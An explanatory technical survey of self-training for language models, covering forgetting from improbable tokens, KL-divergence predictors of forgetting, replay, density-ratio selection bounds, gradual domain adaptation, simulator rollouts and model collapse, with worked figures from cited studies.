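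Self-generated data contains fewer of these tokens, but it still contains some. If tokens below the cut-off together have a 1% chance of being drawn at each position, a 1,000-token solution will contain about ten. Sampling only from the most likely candidates, as Singh and colleagues did, removes many of them.

The exposure was also unusually concentrated, with one text filling an eighth of every batch. When the researchers inserted two texts on different themes at once, each caused about as much priming as it did alone, but that is weak evidence about a dataset with thousands of new claims. The models were small, and the dataset covered only 12 keywords. The 10⁻³ figure is therefore more useful for deciding which samples to inspect or add context to than as a general limit for rejecting data.

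### Perplexity and forgetting

Learning from improbable tokens can cause priming, which adds errors to a model's answers. Wu and colleagues studied whether it also causes forgetting, the loss of abilities the model already had. They fine-tuned models on either MBPP or MATH and then tested them on other tasks, including grade-school mathematics, science questions and database queries.

They compared three kinds of training answers. The first was the human-written "ground truth" supplied with each dataset. The second was self-generated answers, for which the model wrote about 32 responses per problem and the researchers kept the correct ones. The third was human solutions that the model had rephrased in its own style. They also trained on the original human solutions with every token whose perplexity was above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4) left out of the loss. These tokens, about 20% to 24%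 of the total, stayed in the text as context.

The table below gives the results for Llama 3 8B. Each cell lists MBPP first, then MATH. The changes are relative, so a fall in accuracy from 50% to 40% counts as −20%.

| Training answers | Average perplexity | Change on other tasks | Change on the practised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4.83 / 2.45 | −34.7% / −14.1% | −2.2% / −17.8% |
| Rephrased | 1.69 / 2.11 | −5.3% / −1.1% | −9.6% / +4.8% |
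| Self-generated | 1.16 / 1.34 | +3.1% / +0.3% | +1.6% / +9.6% |
| Human-written, masked | – | −0.2% / −0.3% | +3.2% / +6.4% |

Masking did about as well as self-generated answers and took minutes of computation instead of many hours. The similar results suggest that the self-generated answers helped mainly because they contained few improbable tokens. But average perplexity does not fully explain forgetting, since the rephrased MATH solutions had nearly the same perplexity as the human ones and caused far less forgetting.

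A control experiment raises a more serious problem for the idea that improbable tokens cause the damage. With Gemma 2 2B on MBPP, ordinary training reduced performance on other tasks by 38.2%. Masking the least probable quarter of tokens eliminated the drop, masking a random quarter reduced it to 8.6%, and masking the *most* probable quarter reduced it to 7.9%. The last result is hard to explain if improbable tokens are responsible, because that model still trained on all of them, and the tokens it skipped would have had gradients close to zero. The ordinary training run may have been unusually unstable, so that almost any change would have helped.

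The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also made a large difference. Without any masking, lowering it by a factor of 200 cut Llama's performance loss on other tasks from 34.7% to 1.6%, and performance on the practised task improved slightly. Masking still did better at the lower rate, with gains of 1.4% on other tasks and 2.2% on MBPP, but its advantage was much smaller than in the headline comparison.

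Masking also protects a model partly by leaving it almost unchanged. The total change in Llama's weights, measured as a single distance, was 0.55 with masking and 17.75 without. When other techniques kept the change similarly small, most of those models still forgot more than the masked one, so the small change doesn't fully explain the protection. However, a penalty on KL divergence did nearly as well as masking: the model lost only 0.2% on other tasks and gained 2.2% on the one it trained on.

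### Two sources of reasoning for the same puzzle

Zhang and colleagues compared training data for teaching Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, to solve jigsaw puzzles. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled the pieces and trained the model to give the correct order. Before training, it solved none of the test puzzles.

One dataset contained only the answers. Another added reasoning written by GPT-4o, which had been shown the answer. For a third, the researchers trained a copy of the model with reinforcement learning until it could solve most puzzles, had it write out its reasoning, and kept the correct solutions. They then fine-tuned the original model on each dataset. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version. The first of the older tasks is finding an object in a picture from a description, and the second is a general test of answering questions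 about images.

| Training | Puzzles solved | Finding objects | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 90.0 | 62.8 |
| Answers only | 80% | 32.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o reasoning | 78% | 52.5 | 59.1 |
| Reasoning from the trained copy | 81% | 81.4 | 60.4 |
| Reinforcement learning itself | 75% | 89.4 | 64.4 |

All four methods taught the puzzle, but they damaged older abilities to very different degrees. Reasoning from the trained copy had lower perplexity under the original model than GPT-4o's reasoning and caused less forgetting. The same order held for text-only models trained on mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions fell from 80.6 to 64.4 after training on GPT-4o's reasoning, but only to 80.0 after training on the reinforcement-learning copy's output.

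The scores may overstate this forgetting. After training on answers alone, the model often responded to object-finding questions with a list of numbers, the format for the puzzles, instead of the coordinates the test required, so it may still have been able to locate the object.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why low perplexity should help preserve older abilities. For small training steps, the effect of learning text A on text B is nearly the same as the effect of learning B on A. So if learning the older material made a new text more probable, learning the new text should make the older material more probable. But a text can have low perplexity because of some other part of the model's training, so low perplexity does not guarantee that a particular older ability is safe.

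Flawed reasoning can also preserve older abilities. In another test, the researchers collected reasoning from a copy that still solved fewer than 5% of puzzles, then paired that reasoning with the correct answers. Fine-tuning on these pairs worked about as well as using the expert copy's reasoning, both for learning the puzzle and for retaining older abilities, even though much of the reasoning could not have led to the attached answers. Training on a sample can therefore carry little risk of forgetting and still teach the model a false explanation.

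### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

How training changes the model matters most, but perplexity describes only the training data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much the model forgot.

Their most precise evidence comes from a toy problem. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It could answer "even" by naming any even digit, so many different sets of outputs were equally correct. The researchers then trained it on digits alone in several ways and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 80% for total variation distance and at most 58% for measures of how far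 the weights had moved.

In their language-model experiments, R² was 0.71. This is still a strong relationship, but the often-quoted 0.96 applies only to the toy network.

They also explain why on-policy data, which the current model has just produced, should cause less forgetting. Suppose a model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and gives wrong answers the remaining 0.2. If we keep only its correct answers, their proportions are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, which is the smallest possible for a distribution that is always correct. If a human-written dataset always uses the third answer, a model that matches it is also always correct, but its divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

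To test this idea directly on the toy problem, the researchers worked out which correct labels would change the network least and used them for ordinary supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, which supports the view that the distribution of the training data matters more than the algorithm. However, the theory minimises KL divergence with the new model's distribution first, while the best predictor of forgetting had the original model's distribution first. In the toy problem, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well, with R² of 0.93 and 0.96.

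Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but the link between forgetting and KL divergence did not always hold in their experiments. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. When Llama 3.1 8B learned the arithmetic puzzles from a larger model's correct answers, its accuracy rose by 25.5 points, but its average score on other tasks fell by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks. Removing the usual KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of their tests.

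In the same study, a fixed training set of correct answers written by the initial model still caused severe forgetting. New answers generated at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts) caused little or none. An answer that was on-policy when the model wrote it may become off-policy as training changes the model.

This seems to contradict the masking study, in which a fixed set of self-generated answers preserved other abilities well. The learning rate may partly explain the difference. Chen and colleagues normally used 10⁻⁴, five times the rate in the masking study's main Llama runs. When they lowered the rate to 10⁻⁵, the model forgot less but also learned less. Even if answers have low perplexity at the start, large or repeated updates on them can still make a model forget.

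In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues dispute the idea that reinforcement learning naturally prevents forgetting. They used reinforcement learning to train models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in succession, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. The models forgot a substantial amount of what they had learned on earlier tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that previous studies understated the problem by using older datasets, which the models might have seen before, or a single narrow task such as the jigsaw puzzle.

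In their view, KL divergence matters, but researchers should measure it on the old tasks. If rewards on an old task vary by at most B, and answers have up to H tokens, the loss in average reward is at most

B × √(H × D / 2),

where D is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new models, measured on the old task's prompts and the old model's answers. Suppose that reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If answers have 100 tokens and D is 0.0002, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. For answers of 1,000 tokens the limit is 32 points. If D is 0.02, even the limit for 100 tokens is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

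A low KL divergence on the new task does not guarantee that the model's behavior on other tasks is unchanged. A model could answer every new mathematics question exactly as before, giving a KL divergence of zero on those questions, and still produce nonsense in French. But changes on one task often accompany changes on another because the model uses the same parameters for both. This would explain why Shenfeld and colleagues found a strong correlation, and why it might not hold for other combinations of tasks. Luo and colleagues accept KL on the new task as a substitute for KL on the other task when the two have sufficiently similar prompts.

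The bound is limited because a large divergence does not prove that a model has forgotten anything. The model may only have learned to phrase its correct answers differently. A sensible approach for developers is to track KL divergence on the new task as an easily measured warning sign, and to measure both divergence and accuracy on a sample of older tasks before relying on the result.

### Confident conflicts

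Some improbable tokens may be much more harmful than others. In a confident conflict, the model is almost certain of one token but the training text contains another. An improbable token can also appear where the model has no strong expectation, such as the surname of a new character. If the token has the same probability in both cases, the loss is the same, but the training step has different effects.

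Suppose that the token in the text has probability 0.001. In the confident case, another token has probability 0.99 and nine others have 0.001 each. In the uncertain case, all 1,000 possible tokens have probability 0.001. If one step changes the logits by the size of the gradient, the probabilities become:

| Token | Confident case | Uncertain case |
|---|---|---|
| The token in the text | 0.001 → 0.0072 | 0.001 → 0.0027 |
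| The model's favourite | 0.99 → 0.969 | – |
| Each other token | 0.001 → 0.0026 | 0.001 → 0.0010 |

In the confident case, the step also makes the nine other improbable tokens 2.6 times as likely, although none of them appeared in the text. This happens because the step lowers the probability of the most likely token, and the probability it loses goes to all the alternatives. In the uncertain case, the probabilities of the other tokens hardly change.

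Entropy is about 0.08 nats in the confident case and 6.9 in the uncertain one, so a filter could distinguish them by masking a token only when both its probability and the entropy at that position are low. Wu and colleagues' rule uses only probability, so it would mask the token in both cases and lose whatever the model could have learned from the uncertain case, which is harmless.

The priming experiments do not settle whether this narrower rule would work better. Sun and colleagues also measured entropy, which predicted priming less consistently than keyword probability did. But low entropy alone does not identify a conflict, since a model is also confident about many tokens it predicts correctly. Testing the rule requires comparing equally improbable tokens at high-entropy and low-entropy positions.

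Filtering out confident conflicts would also remove some of the most valuable corrections. For the questions that the smaller *Tempo-Zero* model unanimously got wrong, the correct answers would probably have looked like confident conflicts. If a verifier confirms such an answer, training on it with a smaller learning rate or adding an explanation that leads up to it may be better than rejecting it.

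### Replaying the model's own output

Replay, a long-established way to limit forgetting, mixes older training data with the new. Developers who fine-tune a public model rarely have its original training data, but they can have the model answer older kinds of prompts before training and use those answers instead.

Reducing the average loss on this self-generated replay reduces the KL divergence of the original model from the current one. This follows from the earlier identity, because the loss is the average surprise of the original model's answers under the current model. If the prompts come from the older tasks, this divergence is the same kind as the one in Luo and colleagues' bound.

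Replay also corrects the model only when it has drifted. Suppose the original model chose a certain token 70% of the time, and that token appears in the replay data at the same rate. At first, the average gradient on the token's logit is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, so replay doesn't change it. If training on a new task raises the probability to 0.9, the average gradient becomes 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and replay pushes the logit back down.

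Replay can pull the model back only if the answers come from the frozen original model. If the developer replaced them with new answers from the current model, the token would appear 90% of the time, the average gradient would again be zero and nothing would pull the model back. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for new-task data, where fresh answers were better. The difference is that checking new-task answers for correctness gives the model a direction to move in, while replay answers record where it started.

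The record includes the original model's mistakes and covers only the prompts someone thought to include. If the model also writes the prompts, it will tend to write about common subjects more often than rare ones, so the abilities it uses least will get the least protection. Filtering the replay answers for correctness could remove some mistakes, but the average gradient would then no longer start at zero, so replay itself would change the model.

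## How large a step away from real data can self-training survive?

Tracking KL divergence can show a developer that a model is changing, but not how much change is safe. Four theoretical results set explicit limits on how strongly selection can favour any one sample, how far data can move in one round, how long a learned simulator can run, and how much several simulators can disagree before a simulation stops. Three of these results come from settings much simpler than language models.

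### A limit on what selection can amplify

Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's samples is harmful in a way that nobody has thought to check for. If a developer scores the samples and trains on the top 1%, at most one in 100 of the selected samples will be harmful. In the worst case, the developer keeps every harmful sample while discarding 99% of all samples, so the harmful share rises 100-fold. This limit holds for any score, even one that systematically favours the harmful samples.

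More generally, let p be the distribution before selection and q the distribution after it. If q(x) ≤ C × p(x) for every sample x, then adding up this inequality over any set B of harmful samples gives

q(B) ≤ C × p(B).

Keeping a share s of the samples gives C = 1/s, so the best 1% corresponds to C = 100.

The idea comes from Jessica Taylor's work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that an agent that maximises an incomplete objective can find solutions its operators never wanted. For example, an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. Taylor proposed a "quantilizer" instead. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by Ryan Carey, defines this as an agent that picks a random action from the top share of a base distribution, ranked by the stated objective. People rarely cause crashes by accident,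 so if the base distribution is human behaviour and the top share is 1/C, the quantilizer multiplies that small probability by at most C. Carey adds that people may forget to penalise some failures, but shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design to build. The bound is easier to apply to a data filter, because C depends only on how the filter selects. Choosing the best of N samples can't raise any sample's probability by more than a factor of N. Keeping only correct answers gives C = 1 / (share of answers that are correct). In Singh and colleagues' recipe, C would be 1.25 for an easy problem that the model solves 80% of the time and 32 for a hard one that it solves once in 32 attempts. Filtering can therefore increase the frequency of an unsound trick that happens to produce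 right answers much more on hard problems than on easy ones.

The factors multiply over rounds. Song and colleagues' self-review filters kept the best quarter of a model's programs, so C was 4 in each round. If the model reproduced the selected programs exactly each time, the limit after five rounds would be 4⁵ = 1,024. A flaw that began in one program in 10,000 could then end up in one in ten.

A limit on KL divergence gives much less protection against rare harms than a limit on the density ratio. Suppose one in 10,000 of the original samples is harmful. Selecting the best 1% of samples produces a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and can raise the harmful share to at most 1%. Another distribution with the same KL divergence could contain 57% harmful samples. Raising the harmful share to 1% while changing nothing else produces a KL divergence of only 0.036 nats. KL divergence is an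 average over all samples, so a very large density ratio on a few of them barely affects it.

The density-ratio bound requires knowing how common the harm was at the start. Establishing with 95% confidence that it was rarer than one in 10,000 requires checking about 30,000 random samples without finding a case. The bound also applies only to the selected data, not to the model that learns from it. In Sun and colleagues' priming experiments, models repeated a new word in contexts where the training text had never used it, and limiting how the data is selected does not rule out this behavior.

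### Moving the data gradually

The density ratio is infinite wherever the new data lies outside the support of the old, so the bound cannot cover such a shift. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) studied this kind of shift in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. One of their datasets, Portraits, contains photographs of American high school seniors over many decades. They trained a gender classifier on 2,000 labelled photographs taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% on photographs from 1969 to 1973.

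They also had 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years in between, which gradual self-training uses in chronological order:

1. The current classifier assigns pseudo-labels to the next group of photographs.
2. A filter removes the 10% of photographs about which the classifier is least confident.
3. A new classifier trains on the rest and becomes the current one.

Another test of the method used handwritten digits. The labelled digits were rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, the test digits by 55 to 60 degrees, and the unlabelled digits by angles in between. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

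| Use of unlabelled images | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training directly on the target images | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all images in one pool | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 87.9% |

The pooled version is the most informative comparison, since it used the same images as the gradual version and lacked only their order.

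### Why each step has to stay within the margin

In the theory behind these results, Kumar and colleagues measure each step by its Wasserstein-infinity distance, the smallest ρ for which one distribution can be turned into the other without moving any point by more than ρ. They measure it separately for each class and use the larger value.

The analysis covers linear classifiers, which give each point x a score w·x + b and predict its class from the score's sign. The length of w is at most R, so moving a point by a distance d changes its score by at most R × d. The loss is 1 for a point on the wrong side, 0 for a point on the correct side whose score has an absolute value of at least 1, and between 0 and 1 for other points on the correct side. A point with zero loss would therefore have to move at least 1/R, the margin, to end up on the wrong side.

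If ρ is smaller than 1/R and the proportions of the two classes stay the same, then with high probability

new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error,

where α* is the loss of the best possible classifier on the new data. The sampling error shrinks as the number of unlabelled points grows.

The fraction arises because a point that gets the wrong pseudo-label after moving by ρ must have had a score of at most ρR before the move, and therefore a loss of at least 1 − ρR. If ρR is 0.5 and the average loss was 1%, no more than 2% of the points can have wrong pseudo-labels. Those labels can raise a good classifier's measured loss by up to 2 percentage points and lower a bad one's by the same amount, so training may settle on a classifier with a true loss of 4%.

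If α* and the sampling error are both zero, a starting loss of 1% can grow to 4%, 16% and then 64% over three such rounds, but a starting loss of zero stays at zero.

Smaller steps do not necessarily help, because the bound multiplies the loss by at least 2 at each step. Over a total distance of 1.6 margins, it multiplies the loss by 100 with two equal steps, 79 with three, 123 with four and 1,526 with eight. It gives no guarantee for a single step of that size. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a classifier with zero loss gets every point wrong after two small shifts, and self-training directly on the final data does not correct it.

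The exponential growth in the loss that the proof allows can actually occur. In one constructed sequence of distributions, gradual self-training raises a loss of 1% to at least 50% within 14 steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. With more favourable data, the loss need not grow. For instance, gradual self-training with unlimited data finds the best classifier at every step if each class is a round Gaussian cloud, the classes stay far enough apart, the shifts are small and the first classifier is close to the best one.

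Self-training also needs something that makes the model change, because a classifier's own labels already match its predictions. The average gradient is zero for the same reason when a model replays its own current output. Kumar and colleagues used regularisation, which discourages large weights and so favours a wide margin. They also used hard labels, which replace a prediction such as "70% female" with "female". In a separate comparison on the rotated digits, accuracy was 83.8% with both, 45.8% without regularisation and 44.1% with soft labels.

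### Why KL divergence is the wrong distance here

Kumar and colleagues also tried moving between the same two sets of digits by replacing another 5% of the upright digits at each step with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, instead of rotating all the digits a little further. Although each step changed the total variation distance by at most about 0.05, accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as the 33.0% from training directly on the target.

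The replaced digits were as unfamiliar to the classifier in the first step as they would have been in the last. Each step was large in Wasserstein-infinity distance because some digits had to rotate by about 55 degrees.

KL divergence and total variation distance can rank two shifts in the wrong order. Suppose that every point in a dataset is at 0 on a line. If they all move to 0.1, the old and new distributions do not overlap, so total variation distance is 1 and KL divergence is infinite, but the Wasserstein-infinity distance is 0.1. If 1% of the points move to 10 instead, total variation distance is 0.01, but the Wasserstein-infinity distance is 10. A classifier with a margin of 1 could adapt to the first shift but might fail on every point that moved in the second.

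### A better bound that explains less

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential growth with addition. For T steps with n unlabelled samples each, the final loss in their bound is the starting loss plus terms of the order of

TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

ignoring logarithms. Here Δ is the average Wasserstein distance per step, so TΔ is the length of the whole path. T/√n is the sampling error that builds up over the steps, and 1/√(nT) reflects the total amount of data. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) presents the same kind of analysis and also draws conclusions about which intermediate data to use.

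Wang and colleagues conclude that there is a best number of steps and that the intermediate data should lie along the shortest path to the target. In their experiments on four datasets, the error fell and then rose as the number of steps grew. The bound supports this less clearly. For a fixed path length and equal constants, the last two terms add up to (T + 1/√T)/√n, which is 2/√n for one step and 4.5/√n for four. A larger number of steps can be best only if the constants the formula omits are favourable.

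The bound also does not explain why self-training helps. It relies on a lemma that limits how much *any* classifier's loss can differ between two distributions, in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between them. The lemma therefore gives the original classifier, with no further training, a guarantee of the same form but without the sampling error from pseudo-labels. Yet on Portraits, that classifier was 8.5 points less accurate than gradual self-training.

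Another difficulty is that the bound allows other versions of Wasserstein distance, including the average distance points must move. Measured in degrees of rotation, this average is the same for turning 5% of the digits by 55 degrees as for turning all of them by 2.75 degrees. Yet self-training failed with the first kind of step, which replaces digits, and worked with the second, which rotates them all. Kumar and colleagues' bound is far more pessimistic, but its distance measure distinguishes the path that worked from the one that failed.

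### Short simulations that start from real data

A learned simulator instead drifts because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. If an error puts a simulated robot in a slightly impossible position, the next prediction starts from a position that wasn't in the simulator's training data.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proposed model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which limits how far such errors can build up. It trains a policy, the part of a system that chooses actions, for simulated robots. A physics engine stands in for the real world, and an ensemble of neural networks learns to predict what the engine will do. MBPO generates short "branched rollouts" by picking a state that really occurred and simulating only the next k steps from there, rather than whole episodes from the beginning.

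The real starting states come from older policies, which may have visited different states from the ones the current policy would visit. Increasing k makes the rollout longer, which gives the current policy more influence over the states in the training data but also adds more simulator error.

Janner and colleagues expressed this trade-off in two bounds, both of the form

true return ≥ simulated return − 2r × penalty.

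The return is the total reward, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1, and r is the largest possible reward. Let δ be the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the old and new policies' choices of action. Let m be the simulator's average error, also in total variation distance, in the states the *old* policy visits. The penalty in the first bound is

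γᵏ⁺¹δ/(1 − γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)δ/(1 − γ) + k(m + 2δ)/(1 − γ).

Adding one more simulated step reduces the first two terms by a total of γᵏδ/(1 − γ) and increases the last term by (m + 2δ)/(1 − γ). Since γᵏ is never greater than 1, the increase is always larger. The penalty is therefore smallest at k = 0, which means not using the simulator at all.

This bound is so pessimistic because it assumes that the simulator gets worse very quickly as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues measured how fast this happened and found that simulators trained on more data held up better under new policies. Their second bound therefore uses m′, the simulator's error in the states the *new* policy visits:

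γᵏ⁺¹δ/(1 − γ)² + γᵏδ/(1 − γ) + km′/(1 − γ).

An extra step now reduces the penalty as long as m′ is less than γᵏδ. If γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.1, the best length is 69 steps when m′ is 0.05, 23 steps when m′ is 0.08, and again zero when m′ is 0.1 or more. The best length depends on how the simulator's error compares with the change in the policy, so no single number of steps is safe for every simulator.

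The second bound gives a reason to use short rollouts, but it doesn't provide a useful guarantee. In the example with 23 steps and a maximum reward of 1, it subtracts about 1,955 from the simulated return, while the largest possible return is 100. The bound also depends on m′, which is hard to control because the simulator learns from data collected by earlier policies.

### The rollout lengths that worked

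The experiments provide better evidence for short rollouts than the bounds do. On Hopper, in which a one-legged robot learns to hop, the best schedule started with one-step rollouts and gradually lengthened them to 15 steps. One-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. For other tasks, the researchers used either one-step rollouts or rollouts that grew to 25 steps. On Ant, which uses a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what a leading method without a simulator achieved in 3 million.

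Rollouts of 500 steps on Hopper were too inaccurate to learn from effectively. Training on 200-step rollouts also worked less well than training on shorter ones, even though the simulator was accurate enough at that length.

Long rollouts do not always go wrong. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024), in *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, simulated a cart balancing a pole. When they fed the simulator a fixed list of actions, its predictions drifted further and further from the truth. When a policy instead chose each action after looking at the simulated state, it could correct small errors along the way, and the predictions stayed close to the truth for hundreds of steps unless the simulator had trained for only one pass through the data.

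The real data came from episodes of random actions, which lasted 22 steps on average before the pole fell. Yet simulations of 1,000 steps estimated a policy's return with a typical error of 3.9, compared with 26.1 for a standard method without a simulator. Balancing a pole is a particularly favourable task because a good policy keeps bringing the system back to the middle, where real data is plentiful. Wissmann and colleagues tested only this task, so although their result shows that errors need not compound, it doesn't show that this is usual.

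### Stopping where simulators disagree

Some simulations reach unfamiliar states much sooner than others, but a fixed number of steps sets the same limit for all of them. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used a rule that depends on which states the simulation has reached. The method is for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns entirely from an existing dataset and cannot correct its mistakes by trying things out.

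MOReL uses an ensemble of four simulators. For a state s and an action a, each simulator i predicts a next state fᵢ(s, a), and the disagreement is the largest distance between any two predictions:

disagreement(s, a) = max ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖.

If the models' disagreement exceeds a cut-off, the simulation stops and the policy usually receives a penalty, so it learns to avoid places where its training data gives it little information. The standard cut-off is the mean disagreement on the real data plus β standard deviations, where the developer chooses β.

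In the idealised version, the simulation continues only where the simulator's error is guaranteed to be at most α in total variation distance. Kidambi and colleagues proved that, if the simulator has the right starting states, a policy's value in this cautious simulator can exceed its true value by at most 2γrα/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and r is the maximum reward. With γ = 0.99 and r = 1, this limit is about 2 when α is 0.0001 and about 198 when α is 0.01. Values can only range from −100 to 100, so an error of 1% per step is too large for a useful guarantee.

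The MOReL paper also shows that this caution can make the method miss the best policy if that policy would soon enter an area the data doesn't cover. The earlier this happens, the greater the possible loss. In the worst case, no other offline method can avoid such a loss either, because the dataset doesn't contain the necessary information.

The practical rule has no such guarantee, since the simulators can agree and all be wrong. Kidambi and colleagues therefore tested it on Hopper with several cut-offs. Each cut-off in the table is a multiple of the largest disagreement in the real data. The simulation stopped when disagreement reached the cut-off, with no additional penalty.

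| Cut-off | Value in the simulator | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| None | 3,656 | 2,810 |

The best cut-off was the largest disagreement in the real data, which rejects no real samples and is therefore looser than a cut-off that rejects the most unusual 5% of the corpus. The strictest cut-off did worse than having none. Kidambi and colleagues explain that stopping simulated runs early makes learning slow and erratic, while never stopping them lets the policy exploit the simulator's mistakes.

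The table covers a single task and has no error bars, so the small difference between the results at cut-offs of 0.5 and 1 may not mean much. The direction of the simulator's error is more informative. The simulator underestimated the policy's true value at cut-offs up to 1 and overestimated it at looser ones, by 218 at a cut-off of 5 and by 846 with no cut-off. Kidambi and colleagues recommend a stricter cut-off when the overestimate is large, but measuring it requires running the policy in the real environment. They also used real runs to choose the method's settings, although the policy did not train on those runs.

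### What carries over to language models

The density-ratio bound applies to text without modification because it assumes nothing about what the samples are, but it requires a limit on the ratio for whole texts. If each token's probability can rise by up to 10%, the probability of a 100-token text can rise by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000.

The Wasserstein-infinity condition is much harder to transfer. It needs a distance under which small changes don't alter the correct label, and ordinary distances between texts lack this property. Changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong, while two valid proofs of the same theorem can have almost no wording in common. The margin 1/R also has no known equivalent for language models, so nobody can check whether a new set of problems is within it.

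The experiment with the replaced digits still offers a warning for curriculum design. A curriculum is gradual in the relevant sense only if the new problems are slightly harder than the ones the model can already solve. If a developer adds 5% of extremely hard problems in each round, the mixture changes slowly, but each new problem is as far beyond the model's ability as it would be if they were all added at once.

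The formula for gradual self-training also gives a rough idea of how many errors an outside check would need to correct. At ρR = 0.5, the loss can quadruple each round. If a verifier corrected three-quarters of the wrong pseudo-labels, the factor would fall from 4 to 1, and the loss would no longer have to grow. R-Zero had no verifier of this kind, and its share of wrong pseudo-labels grew more slowly than in the theorem's worst case, though the theorem's assumptions don't hold for R-Zero.

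Branched rollouts have the clearest equivalent when a language model simulates something outside itself, such as a customer, a website or the output of a program. A developer could start from a point in a real conversation and have the model generate only the next few turns, because the simulated customer may become less realistic with every turn, just as the simulated robot does.

Writing a proof is different because the model doesn't have to predict an outside world. When it adds a token, the text changes by exactly that token, so the simulator error in Janner and colleagues' bounds is zero. A false step can still ruin everything after it, but limiting the proof's length would address this only indirectly and would also exclude long, correct proofs. Checking the steps is more direct, and could also give the model the kind of feedback that kept Wissmann and colleagues' simulations from drifting.

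Starting from real data still matters for such tasks. Singh and colleagues returned to a trusted corpus of human-made problems in every round, whereas R-Zero's Challenger wrote its own questions, and mistakes or biases in those could carry over into the answers.

For language models, MOReL's detector would have the usual drawbacks of an ensemble, since it would need a lot of compute and its members could share mistakes. MOReL's method for choosing the cut-off is easier to adopt. A developer would compare disagreement on generated data with disagreement on real data, try several cut-offs, and test each resulting model on trusted questions not used to generate or filter the data. Relying on the model's success with its own questions would be like relying on the simulator's values in the Hopper table, where using no cut-off appears best.

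## Does drift build up over generations of self-training?

Self-training can lose variety even if every sample is correct and no filter favours some samples over others. Suppose one solution in 1,000 in the trusted corpus uses a rare method, and a model learns from 1,000 solutions drawn at random. The chance that none of them uses the method is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If each model reproduces its training data exactly and each new model learns only from 1,000 samples of the previous one's output, a method that has disappeared never returns. Finite sampling is enough to cause this loss, unlike the narrowing in the earlier sharpening example, which came from a self-scoring filter.

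The chance that the method has disappeared rises to 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten. If the corpus contains 100 such methods, they make up 10% of its solutions. After ten generations, about 16 remain, but on average they still make up 10%, because the surviving methods have become more common. Anyone who tracked only the total share of unusual solutions would probably miss the loss.

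### Training only on the latest output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of degradation model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety. The paper attributes collapse to finite samples, models that cannot represent the data fully, and training methods that do not find the best available model.

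They tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation for each 64-token block of that text, and the next generation was trained on those continuations. Fine-tuning on the real text had reduced perplexity on test text from 115 to 34. Training on generated text raised perplexity again, but the paper describes the increase ambiguously, as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

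When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance declined only slightly. That version also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the real data may not explain the whole difference. Both versions generated text with beam search, which probably made the results worse because it looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out rare wording even when the model has learned it.

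Compared with earlier generations, later ones produced more text that was highly probable under the original model, but also more text that the original model would almost never have generated.

### Keeping the earlier data

Developers rarely delete their old data before training a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares replacement, in which each generation trains only on the latest output, with accumulation, in which it trains on the original data and all the output so far. The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset the same size as TinyStories.

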